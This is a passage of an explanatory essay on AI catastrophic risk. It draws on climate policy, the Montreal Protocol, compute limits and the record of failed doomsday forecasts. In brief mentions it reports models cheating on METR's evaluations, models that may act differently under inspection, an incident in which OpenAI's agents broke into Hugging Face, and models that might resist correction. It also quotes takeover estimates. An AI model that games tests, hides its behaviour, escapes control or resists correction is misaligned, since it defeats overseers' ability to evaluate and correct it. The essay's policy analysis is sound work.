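Estimates of the overall risk therefore vary widely. Dahlgren quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who puts the chance of losing control above 90 percent if companies can release superintelligence without regulation. She also reports that Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40 percent, and that Jonas Vollmer puts the chance of AI systems killing people and running the world at 20 percent. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that the danger is real but denies that it is as pressing as "alarmists" think.

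Weitzman's formula can't settle this disagreement, because its result depends on the risk estimate in dispute. If *λ* is 100, someone who puts the risk at 20 percent should give up 95 percent of consumption to remove it, while someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should give up 1 percent. High estimates of the risk all give similar answers, and these are sacrifices that no society would make.

Some possibilities may have no usable probability distribution. The political scientist Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes rare events in the tail of a distribution from events that nobody has imagined, and thinks both climate change and AI involve the second kind of uncertainty. Remedies can also carry extreme risks. Weitzman asked how the tail of climate risk compares with the tails of proposed solutions such as nuclear power or geoengineering, the deliberate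 manipulation of the climate. A ban on advanced AI could similarly cause extreme harm if it led to a war or prevented a cure for a future pandemic.

The fat-tail argument refutes the common inference that a small, imprecise probability can safely be treated as zero. It supports research to narrow the estimates, as well as precautions light enough to be worth taking even for someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000. Justifying more burdensome measures requires evidence about AI itself.

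### Is climate policy a useful precedent?

In 2013, MIRI rejected climate change as a guide to how well policymakers would handle AGI. It argued that warming would mostly hurt poor people in poor countries, so the officials who had to act had little personal reason to do so, whereas an AGI disaster would threaten those officials too. It estimated that the poorest people would typically lose about 20 percent of their yearly income. In MIRI's view, only extreme warming could compare with AGI, and it found few scientists who expected even the hottest 5 percent of outcomes by 2100 to do more than begin to make some regions uninhabitable.

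Extreme warming has since come to look less likely, which strengthens the last reason. But *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?*, a paper in Stanford's repository, argues that warming could still threaten civilisation within two or three centuries if sensitivity is high and the climate passes several tipping points. The point about incentives is also sound, but it depends on what officials believe. An official who thinks AGI is decades away, or harmless, has no more personal reason to act than one who expects warming to hurt somebody else. MIRI's comparison of damages assumes that AGI is extremely dangerous, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

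The American law professors Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, look to climate policy for lessons about AGI. In "The Tragedy of the Uncommons" (2016), Wiener argued that societies neglect very rare global disasters because nobody remembers one, and because the threat of a lawsuit can't deter people if no court would survive to hear it. These reasons might explain inaction on both climate change and AGI. If they are why governments neglect extreme climate risks, the difference in damages that MIRI stressed doesn't make climate policy irrelevant to AGI.

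MIRI asked whether governments would cope with AI. Anyone designing a panel or a treaty has a narrower question and needs to examine each institution separately.

### A scientific panel

Two United Nations agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. Hundreds of scientists assess published studies for it, but it does no research of its own. Government representatives approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for governments to reject the findings later. The first assessment, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention two years later.

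The IPCC had several advantages. Scientists had measured carbon dioxide since the 1950s, they agreed on the basic physics, and most of the evidence was public. But agreement about the evidence did not produce enough action. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now roughly 60 percent higher than in 1990.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, suggested in 2023 that oversight of AI could begin with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to a Guardian report reposted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. Two similar efforts now exist. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. About a hundred experts contribute to it, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a forty-member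 scientific panel that must report every year on the opportunities and risks of AI.

AI lacks some of the conditions that helped the IPCC. Much of the best evidence belongs to companies, which can withhold it, as Anthropic did with METR's findings. The field also moves too fast for assessments that take five to seven years. Even between two annual reports, the length of task AI models can complete would grow about sevenfold on METR's middle estimate. To keep up, the AI Safety Report added two shorter updates in late 2025. Its first edition described an "evidence dilemma": governments that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late, while those that act early may adopt measures that prove useless.

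A panel can still be useful without a consensus on the probability of catastrophe. Katzenstein quotes the political scientist Bentley Allan, who found that climate scientists gained influence more by presenting climate change as a security problem with uncertain and possibly catastrophic consequences than by turning uncertainty into calculable risk. The panel is the part of the climate approach that transfers best to AI, because it can summarise evidence and state disagreements fairly even if the two dangers work differently. But it needs access to the evidence, so rules that make developers disclose test results may matter more than the panel's design.

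### Carbon budgets and compute limits

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before warming passes a chosen level. It can be calculated because warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that every 1,000 billion tons causes about 0.45°C of warming. It put the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C at 500 billion tons from the start of 2020, or about twelve years of emissions at the current rate.

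The 1.5°C limit was a political choice, but physics determines how many tons of carbon dioxide would cause that much warming. A ton of carbon dioxide also has the same effect whoever emits it and whenever they do so. Despite these advantages, governments never agreed on how to divide the carbon budget among themselves.

Limits on computing power are the closest equivalent for AI. The number of operations in a training run is easy to define, and large runs need many specialised chips, which inspectors could count. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, but the Act does not ban the models.

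Nobody can convert computing operations to danger as reliably as tons of emissions to degrees of warming. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in two and a half years. A fixed limit on operations would therefore allow more capability every year, and regulators would have to lower it by 60 percent a year to hold capability constant. This schedule is unreliable because the rate of improvement is uncertain. The limit would have to fall by 23 percent a year if efficiency grew 1.3 times annually, and by 84 percent if it grew 6.3 times.

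Computing power also adds up differently from carbon. Warming depends on total emissions, however many emitters there are, but a thousand small models don't have the abilities of one model trained with a thousand times the computation. A worldwide computing budget would therefore restrict harmless uses without necessarily preventing a dangerous training run, while a limit on each run would miss capability that developers add after training. The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* predicted that any numerical limit would be arbitrary, giving the example of a ban on models with more than a trillion parameters.

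An arbitrary number can still help inspectors decide which models to inspect, since they need a starting point. But treating it as the line between safe and unsafe would repeat the mistake that climate campaigners made with 1.5°C.

### The Montreal Protocol and capability thresholds

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was a major success of environmental diplomacy. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the treaty two years later, before researchers had proved what caused the hole.

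The treaty gave each chemical a rating for the damage a ton of it does to ozone, with the most common CFC set at 1. For each group of chemicals, a country's controlled amount is

sum of (tons of each chemical × its rating)

A hundred tons of a CFC with a rating of 0.8 count as 80 tons. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the target to a complete phase-out.

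Clear measurement helped countries agree to phase out CFCs, and so did the economics. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes at moderate cost. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries comply. An American government study put the benefits to the United States at more than a hundred times the cost, mainly because the treaty would prevent skin cancers, and the country would have gained even by acting alone.

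AI companies have set capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards, but these are harder to verify than the Montreal Protocol's limits. The treaty limits how many tons of a substance factories produce, which officials can check against sales and trade records. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, which evaluators can only estimate, as METR's trouble with cheating models showed. Unlike a tank of CFCs, a model might also behave differently during an inspection.

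AI shares the important advantage of having few producers, but it doesn't yet have an equivalent of the substitutes. According to the 2023 essay, safe AI is unlikely ever to become cheaper than unsafe AI in the way that solar power has become cheaper than coal. That may be too pessimistic about ordinary reliability, since customers will pay for systems that follow instructions. But they have little reason to pay extra for protection against a rare global catastrophe, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

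The Montreal Protocol therefore supports the case for treaties that start with modest, checkable limits and tighten them as evidence improves. It gives much less support to current AI capability thresholds, because each company defines its own threshold and judges when it has crossed it. Independent evaluators and a common definition would make these thresholds more like the Protocol's limits, but capability would still be harder to measure than tons of ozone-depleting chemicals.

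### Climate treaties and AI agreements

Agreements on greenhouse gases have achieved much less than the Montreal Protocol. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The Copenhagen summit of 2009 failed to produce a binding successor. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. According to *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?*, even keeping every pledge would be insufficient if climate sensitivity is high, and governments can always reverse their policies.

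The basic problem is that countries can benefit from one another's efforts without making their own. Suppose cutting a ton of emissions prevents $100 of harm worldwide, including $10 in one country. Acting alone, that country gains only if the cut costs less than $10, but the world gains if it costs less than $100. This problem hardly arose with CFCs, because the United States' own share of the benefits was much larger than its costs.

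An AI agreement would need far fewer participants than a climate agreement. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading laboratories and "a dozen or two states that matter". The direct costs may also be lower. Cutting emissions means replacing much of the world's machinery at a cost of trillions of dollars, while testing and monitoring AI systems cost very little in comparison. This comparison changes if safety requires slowing AI development, because people would have to wait for benefits such as a possible cure for cancer, which the essay notes nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would provide.

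Rivalry is a greater obstacle to an AI treaty than to a climate treaty. A country that stays out of a climate treaty gets cheaper energy and perhaps some factories from its neighbours, whereas one that kept developing AI while its rivals paused might gain a lasting military and economic lead. Whether it would want to continue depends on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. If they expected uncontrolled AI to destroy their own country, they would prefer to stop if they could be sure that others had stopped too, and the main difficulty would be verification. If they thought the danger slight, they would want to continue whatever the others did. A scientific assessment that both sides trusted could therefore do more for an AI treaty than the IPCC could do for climate treaties, because countries had a reason to leave emissions cuts to others even when they agreed about the science.

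Governments' positions on climate can also change when their economic interests do, so it is a mistake to decide too early which ones will cooperate. China refused binding targets for years and contributed to the failure of the Copenhagen climate talks. It now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels, though it remains the largest emitter. This is weak evidence that China, or any other country, would accept limits on AI, because China profits from selling solar panels and no country would profit from giving up a technological lead.

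Floods and heatwaves seldom produced the political will for climate policy, though some people expect a serious AI accident to produce it for an agreement on AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* explains the climate case with the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change requires a crisis, a movement that challenges those in power, and ideas ready to replace the old system. After the Hugging Face break-in there were plenty of ideas but no broad movement. In an Anthropic survey that the essay cites, 64 percent of people worried about losing jobs to AI and 27 percent about AI systems going rogue. A movement built on worry about jobs might secure employment rules that do nothing about loss of control.

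### Whether anyone knows the remedy

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told Reuters in May 2023, shortly after he left Google, that it is easy to recommend a response to climate change, namely to stop burning carbon. He did not think it was at all clear what to do about AI.

Dahlgren disagrees and argues that both are now mainly problems of political will. She quotes Shlegeris, who used to think that controlling AI would require a profound new insight. He now believes that developers could remove much of the danger by doing about forty things, none of which seems very hard. This is an informed opinion, but nobody has tested the full list on a system more capable than people. Shlegeris also gives a 40 percent chance of an AI takeover, so he evidently doesn't expect developers to do everything on the list.

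Hinton's contrast between climate change and AI depends partly on timing. In 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as in 2023, and "stop burning carbon" would have meant giving up most of modern industry. "Stop building more capable AI" is similarly simple to state and very expensive to carry out. Climate change became more manageable when engineers made clean energy cheap, and AI safety research might do something similar for AI risk.

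But engineers can tell immediately whether a solar panel produces electricity without burning carbon, whereas a method of controlling AI may work on today's models and fail on a later one that is better at hiding what it does. Hinton's contrast therefore still holds in an important respect, because people lack both a cheap remedy for AI risk and a reliable way to recognise one.

When prevention might fail, it makes sense to prepare for that as well. Climate campaigners resisted this for years. Al Gore, the former American vice president, dismissed adaptation to warming in 1992 as a kind of laziness, and changed his mind only much later. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, now argue that societies should adapt to advanced AI because controlling its development gets harder as more developers become able to build it. Stronger computer security and faster detection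 of new diseases would reduce the harm from many kinds of misuse, whoever built the model. These measures would help far less against an AI system that nobody could shut down, so the case for prevention is much stronger for that danger than for most effects of warming.

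## The argument from failed warnings

People who compare AI with overshoot or climate change usually want others to take warnings about AI more seriously. Others argue that the Club of Rome and Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who lost the bet with Julian Simon, predicted catastrophes that never came, and that warnings about AI deserve as little belief.

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in which he wrote that a campaign of demoralisation against technology had lasted six decades under various names. His list of those names, quoted by 404 Media, begins with "existential risk" and ends with "the limits of growth". In the list, he groups the two without arguing that they belong together.

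James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) makes the argument from failed warnings in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, where he calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says that all the earlier ones proved wrong. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) asks whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, is a false prophet like Ehrlich. The comparison with Ehrlich returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed his words above a 1970 famine forecast by Ehrlich.

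The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Prominent people have often predicted that growth or technology would cause a global catastrophe.
2. Those predictions turned out to be wrong.
3. Warnings about AI are predictions of the same kind.
4. Warnings about AI are therefore probably wrong too.

The argument from failed warnings relies on a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. To estimate whether a new restaurant will survive for five years, a bank might look up what share of earlier restaurants did. This is a sensible start when the bank knows little about the restaurant itself. But the answer depends on whether the bank looks at all restaurants or only those on the same street, and whether it counts a restaurant that moved as closed.

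### Ehrlich's forecasts

Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, made the clearest failed warnings. *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened by announcing that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) compares this forecast with what happened. The world's population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion, the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37 percent around 1970 to 8.2 percent in 2024, and life expectancy rose from 57 years to 73. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere were terrible, but they killed far fewer people than he had forecast.

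He also said that the United States would be rationing water by 1974 and food by 1980, and that he would bet at even money that England would not exist in 2000. An even-money forecast that misses isn't necessarily foolish, but a long run of confident forecasts that all miss in the same direction suggests poor judgment.

The *New York Times* wrote in its obituary of Paul Ehrlich that his predictions had proved "premature". The Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) asks which predictions that describes. The objection is fair because the date is part of a forecast of famine in the 1970s, and removing it produces a different forecast that can never be proved wrong.

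A stranger failure came due on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates:

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people in year *t*, and it becomes infinite in late 2026. The exact day was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The curve stayed close to the actual population for decades. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion, but 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound and that von Foerster's mistake was to treat the conditions of his own time as permanent. Anyone who extends an accelerating curve of AI capability to infinity risks making the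 same mistake.

### Which predictions failed?

So the second step holds for Ehrlich and von Foerster, but not for everything on the usual lists. The 1972 report's forecast runs until 2072, so it doesn't belong in an honest tally of failed warnings. Butterick's *The collapse of complex societies* quotes the hundred-year horizon, which most of the report's detractors omit.

Critics sometimes also omit the conditions attached to a warning. Issues & Insights ridicules President Carter for saying in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Carter said this could happen if oil use kept rising by 5 percent a year, which it did not. His calculation was a version of the exponential index and had the same weaknesses.

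Lewis calls a 2019 warning about the next pandemic a false alarm because it predicted tens of millions of deaths in a short time, and Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. But the 7 million includes only deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than normally would have. The predicted death toll was roughly right or somewhat too high, and the pandemic began within about a year of the warning. It is hard to defend putting this warning on the same list as the zombie apocalypse, as Lewis does.

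Lewis makes one exception to his rule, accepting that global nuclear war was a real threat to humanity's existence. But there has been no global nuclear war either. If that warning was sound, then the absence of a catastrophe can't by itself show that a warning was mistaken. A forecast that something will happen is wrong if it doesn't happen, but a warning that it might happen is wrong only if the risk was never there.

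### Who picks the class

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says he has met the argument hundreds of times, including once about coffee, which people used to fear and which proved harmless. He answers that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin until these had done great harm. Someone who looks for a false alarm will find one, whether false alarms are common or rare, so the listener learns almost nothing from the example. He admits that his own side also picks examples this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. One expert's mistake about what was impossible is very weak evidence about superintelligence.

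Even for a fixed set of warnings, the base rate depends on how they are scored. The sceptical column below counts a warning as right only if the full harm arrived. The generous column also counts warnings that people acted on or that were nearly right, and excludes those that can't yet be judged.

| Warning | What happened | Sceptical count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol will poison the public (1920s) | It harmed children for decades | Right | Right |
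| Population will become infinite in 2026 (1960) | Growth slowed | Wrong | Wrong |
| The odds are three to one against humanity surviving the century (1963) | No nuclear war | Wrong | Undecided |
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s (1968) | Much smaller famines | Wrong | Wrong |
| Growth will end by 2072 without major changes (1972) | Not yet due | Wrong | Undecided |
| CFCs will damage the ozone layer (1974) | An ozone hole, then a treaty | Wrong | Right |
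| The next pandemic will kill tens of millions (2019) | Covid-19 | Wrong | Right |

One in seven warnings comes true on the first count, and three in five on the second. Neither figure is a real base rate, because these famous cases are not a fair sample. A proper estimate would require defining the class of warnings before looking up the outcomes, and including the forgotten ones. Alexander thinks nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

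Comparing AI with a broader class of technologies, instead of comparing warnings, doesn't escape the difficulty. In *The Boring Truth About AI*, published by Project Syndicate, the business scholar Amar Bhidé argues that AI resembles telephones and vaccines, which developed slowly, more than it resembles nuclear weapons. If he is right about the pace, that matters a good deal, because slow development leaves time to fix mistakes. But the argument then depends on the pace of AI, which people can measure directly.

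Calling a fear a panic can also prejudge whether it is correct. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a medium or technology. That definition includes justified responses, so calling the fear of AI a technopanic leaves open whether the fear is correct. In *Why AI will save the world* (2023), Andreessen describes the debate as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia", but he concedes that a moral panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats AI as the latest of many popular apocalypses, but grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs a separate evaluation.

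### Warnings that people acted on

On the date von Foerster had predicted for doomsday, researchers met in Vienna to discuss whether predictions of catastrophe do any good. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that they cited three successful warnings: those about acid rain and the ozone layer, and the pandemic models that led governments to impose lockdowns. In each case, they said, people took the warning seriously and the worst didn't happen.

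If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the prediction will look wrong, so counting it as a failure would penalise the most useful warnings. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* complains that alarmists will treat mass layoffs from AI as proof of the danger, and will say "we caught it just in time" if the layoffs don't happen.

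The two differ in whether anyone measured the cause of the harm and whether the harm lessened when people removed it. Scientists observed ozone thinning over Antarctica as chlorine from CFCs built up in the stratosphere, and the thinning stopped getting worse after the world phased the chemicals out. Lead levels in Americans' blood fell along with sales of leaded petrol. The pandemic models are a weaker case. Many people stayed at home before any government told them to, and researchers still argue over how many deaths the lockdowns themselves prevented.

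Ehrlich can't claim that his warning averted the famines he predicted. He wrote that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". New wheat varieties were already raising harvests in India and Pakistan when his book came out, so their success was not a response to it.

Some governments acted on fears of overpopulation and did terrible harm. The journalist Charles Mann, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, describes programmes that sterilised millions of people, often by coercion. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, is angry that a tribute in a leading scientific journal called Ehrlich a visionary without mentioning that he had wanted India to sterilise men with large families. *The Limits to Growth* also contributed to this history. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced China's one-child policy partly to Song Jian, a missile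 scientist who had encountered population models in the Club of Rome's style on a visit to Europe in 1978.

A false alarm can therefore do great harm if people respond to it with drastic measures. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases most of his case against AI regulation on such harms, not on the record of past warnings. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he warns of "threat inflation" and argues that rules which hold back new technology also hold back whatever would have made people safer. He makes exceptions for particular uses with serious risks, such as automated policing with facial recognition. His argument still applies even if the record of warnings is better than Lewis thinks. It is a much stronger objection to a worldwide ban than to a requirement to test models and publish the results.

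### How far a bad record should lower belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Write the probability of danger as odds, so that 1 percent becomes 1 to 99. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the danger is real, divided by how probable it is if the danger isn't real.

Suppose someone gives a new technology a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe before hearing other opinions, and experts then warn about it. If experts warn about 90 percent of dangerous technologies and 10 percent of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 9. The warning therefore raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, which is a probability of 8.3 percent. A history full of false alarms means that experts warn about much more than 10 percent of harmless technologies. The last column adds further evidence about the technology itself,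 such as a test result ten times as likely if the technology is dangerous.

| Share of harmless technologies that experts warn about (%) | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Probability after the warning (%) | Probability after the test as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8.3 | 48 |
| 30 | 3 | 2.9 | 23 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 13 |
| 90 | 1 | 1.0 | 9.2 |

A bad record can cut the probability from 8.3 percent to 1 percent, but no lower, unless experts are less likely to warn about real dangers than about imaginary ones. In the fable, the boy's false cries were a reason to ignore him, but not evidence that the hills were free of wolves. At its best, then, the failed-warnings argument returns people to whatever they would have believed without the warning.

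The warners' motives also affect how much weight their warnings deserve. The Hindustan Times notes that frightening predictions can help AI companies raise money by advertising how powerful the product is. This is a reason to treat a company's own warnings as weaker evidence, but not to discount a test that outsiders ran.

Specific evidence can restore belief, but the likelihood ratio of ten in the table is generous. Suppose an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was certain to happen at some point if later systems are going to escape control for good, and had a 50 percent chance of happening if developers are going to learn to control them. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a probability of 1.5 percent to 2.9 percent. Several such incidents would raise the odds further, but only to the extent that they are independent, and failures at different companies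 may all come from similar training methods.

The probability someone starts with matters more than any of this. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which forecasters with good records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10 percent within the next decade, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Moving from 0.38 percent to 10 percent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 29. In her book *Prophecy*, which the Irish Times quotes, the philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that estimates vary so much because nobody has a clue, though she thinks the lower ones are probably closer. People who give low estimates and people who give high ones have all heard of Ehrlich, so his failures can't account for the gap between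 them.

### Nobody is left to record an extinction

No one can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would be left to do so. This selection effect means that a list of extinction predictions will show only failures, whether the risks were tiny or enormous.

*Don't Pause AI Research* lists the philosopher Bertrand Russell among the failed prophets because he told *Playboy* in 1963 that humanity might well be extinct by the end of the century, with odds of about three to one against survival. Those odds imply a 25 percent chance of reaching 2000, compared with 95 percent for someone who put the risk at 5 percent. A visitor from another planet who found people alive in 2000 should therefore have shifted the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of 95/25, or 3.8, which is real evidence against Russell's estimate but far from a refutation.

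People on earth may have to revise their beliefs less, because they could not have observed anything except survival. Philosophers disagree about how much less. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. This suggests that survival is some evidence, probably worth a factor between 1 and 3.8. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, which survivors can study, may be better evidence about Russell's odds than survival is.

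For AI, there is a simpler reason why survival so far is little evidence that more capable systems will be safe. In June 2026, METR still thought limited capability was the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control.

None of this excuses Ehrlich's failed forecasts. Pessimists Archive quotes him as saying in 1970 that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", which sounds like Yudkowsky. RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026) gives the rest of the sentence, which says that "the end" meant an utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity. Billions of hungry people would have been alive to observe that breakdown. He came closer to predicting extinction in 1969. The Western Journal's *Paul Ehrlich's 'Population Bomb' Failure Shows the Dangers of Scientific Alarmism* reports him saying that everybody would "disappear in a cloud of blue steam"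 within twenty years unless people were extremely lucky. But his main forecasts were about famine, rationing and death rates, and so was the decline in World3. Survivors would record all of these, so the failures count in full.

The same is true of most warnings about AI. The forecasters who gave extinction a 0.38 percent chance gave a 2.1 percent chance to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so more than four-fifths of the risk they estimated is of a catastrophe with survivors. Nearly everyone would also survive mass unemployment or crippling cyberattacks and could check whether those forecasts were right. People who make such forecasts can't use the selection effect to explain away a failure, and they should lose credibility, as Ehrlich did, if the events don't happen by the predicted dates.

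### "AI is different"

People who worry about AI often answer the failed-warnings argument by denying its third step. They say earlier technologies were tools, while a superintelligent AI would have plans of its own and could outwit anyone who tried to stop it, so no earlier case applies. Critics find this reply too convenient. Since nobody has built such a system, their opponents can respond to any past case by imagining one powerful enough, or different enough in some other way, to make that case irrelevant.

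The complaint is a good one, but sometimes things are different. Nuclear weapons were different from every earlier explosive, as Lewis agrees. That difference was specific, because physicists could calculate how much energy a chain reaction would release, and in 1945 they set one off and measured it. AI has had no such test, and nobody can calculate the danger from first principles.

To justify the exception, people would need to explain why the earlier warnings failed and show that the same causes won't prevent a catastrophe this time. Ehrlich's predictions failed because farmers raised yields and parents chose to have fewer children. High food prices rewarded farmers for raising yields, so nobody had to foresee a catastrophe. With AI, there is no price that rises as loss of control approaches. The nearest equivalent is that developers notice and fix failures because failures embarrass them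 and upset their customers.

In 2026 that correction mostly worked. Companies found the incidents, some of them late, and stopped the training or tests involved. This counts somewhat against the exception. Any of three developments would count in its favor, and people would survive to observe them: failures stayed hidden for longer as models improved, a fix that worked on one model stopped working on a more capable one, or a model kept resisting correction after its developers had tried hard to train it not to.

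Someone who says that AI is too new for Ehrlich's failed predictions to matter also has to argue why other precedents, such as the extinction of the passenger pigeon or the history of climate negotiations, do apply to AI before citing them.

Pessimists Archive demands a date by which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. He can't give one, because his claim is that building a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone, and the passage of time doesn't test that until someone builds one. But he could say what he expects to see in weaker systems and which results would lower his estimate. It is equally fair to ask Lewis what an AI system would have to do before he moved it from his list of panics to the same category as nuclear weapons.
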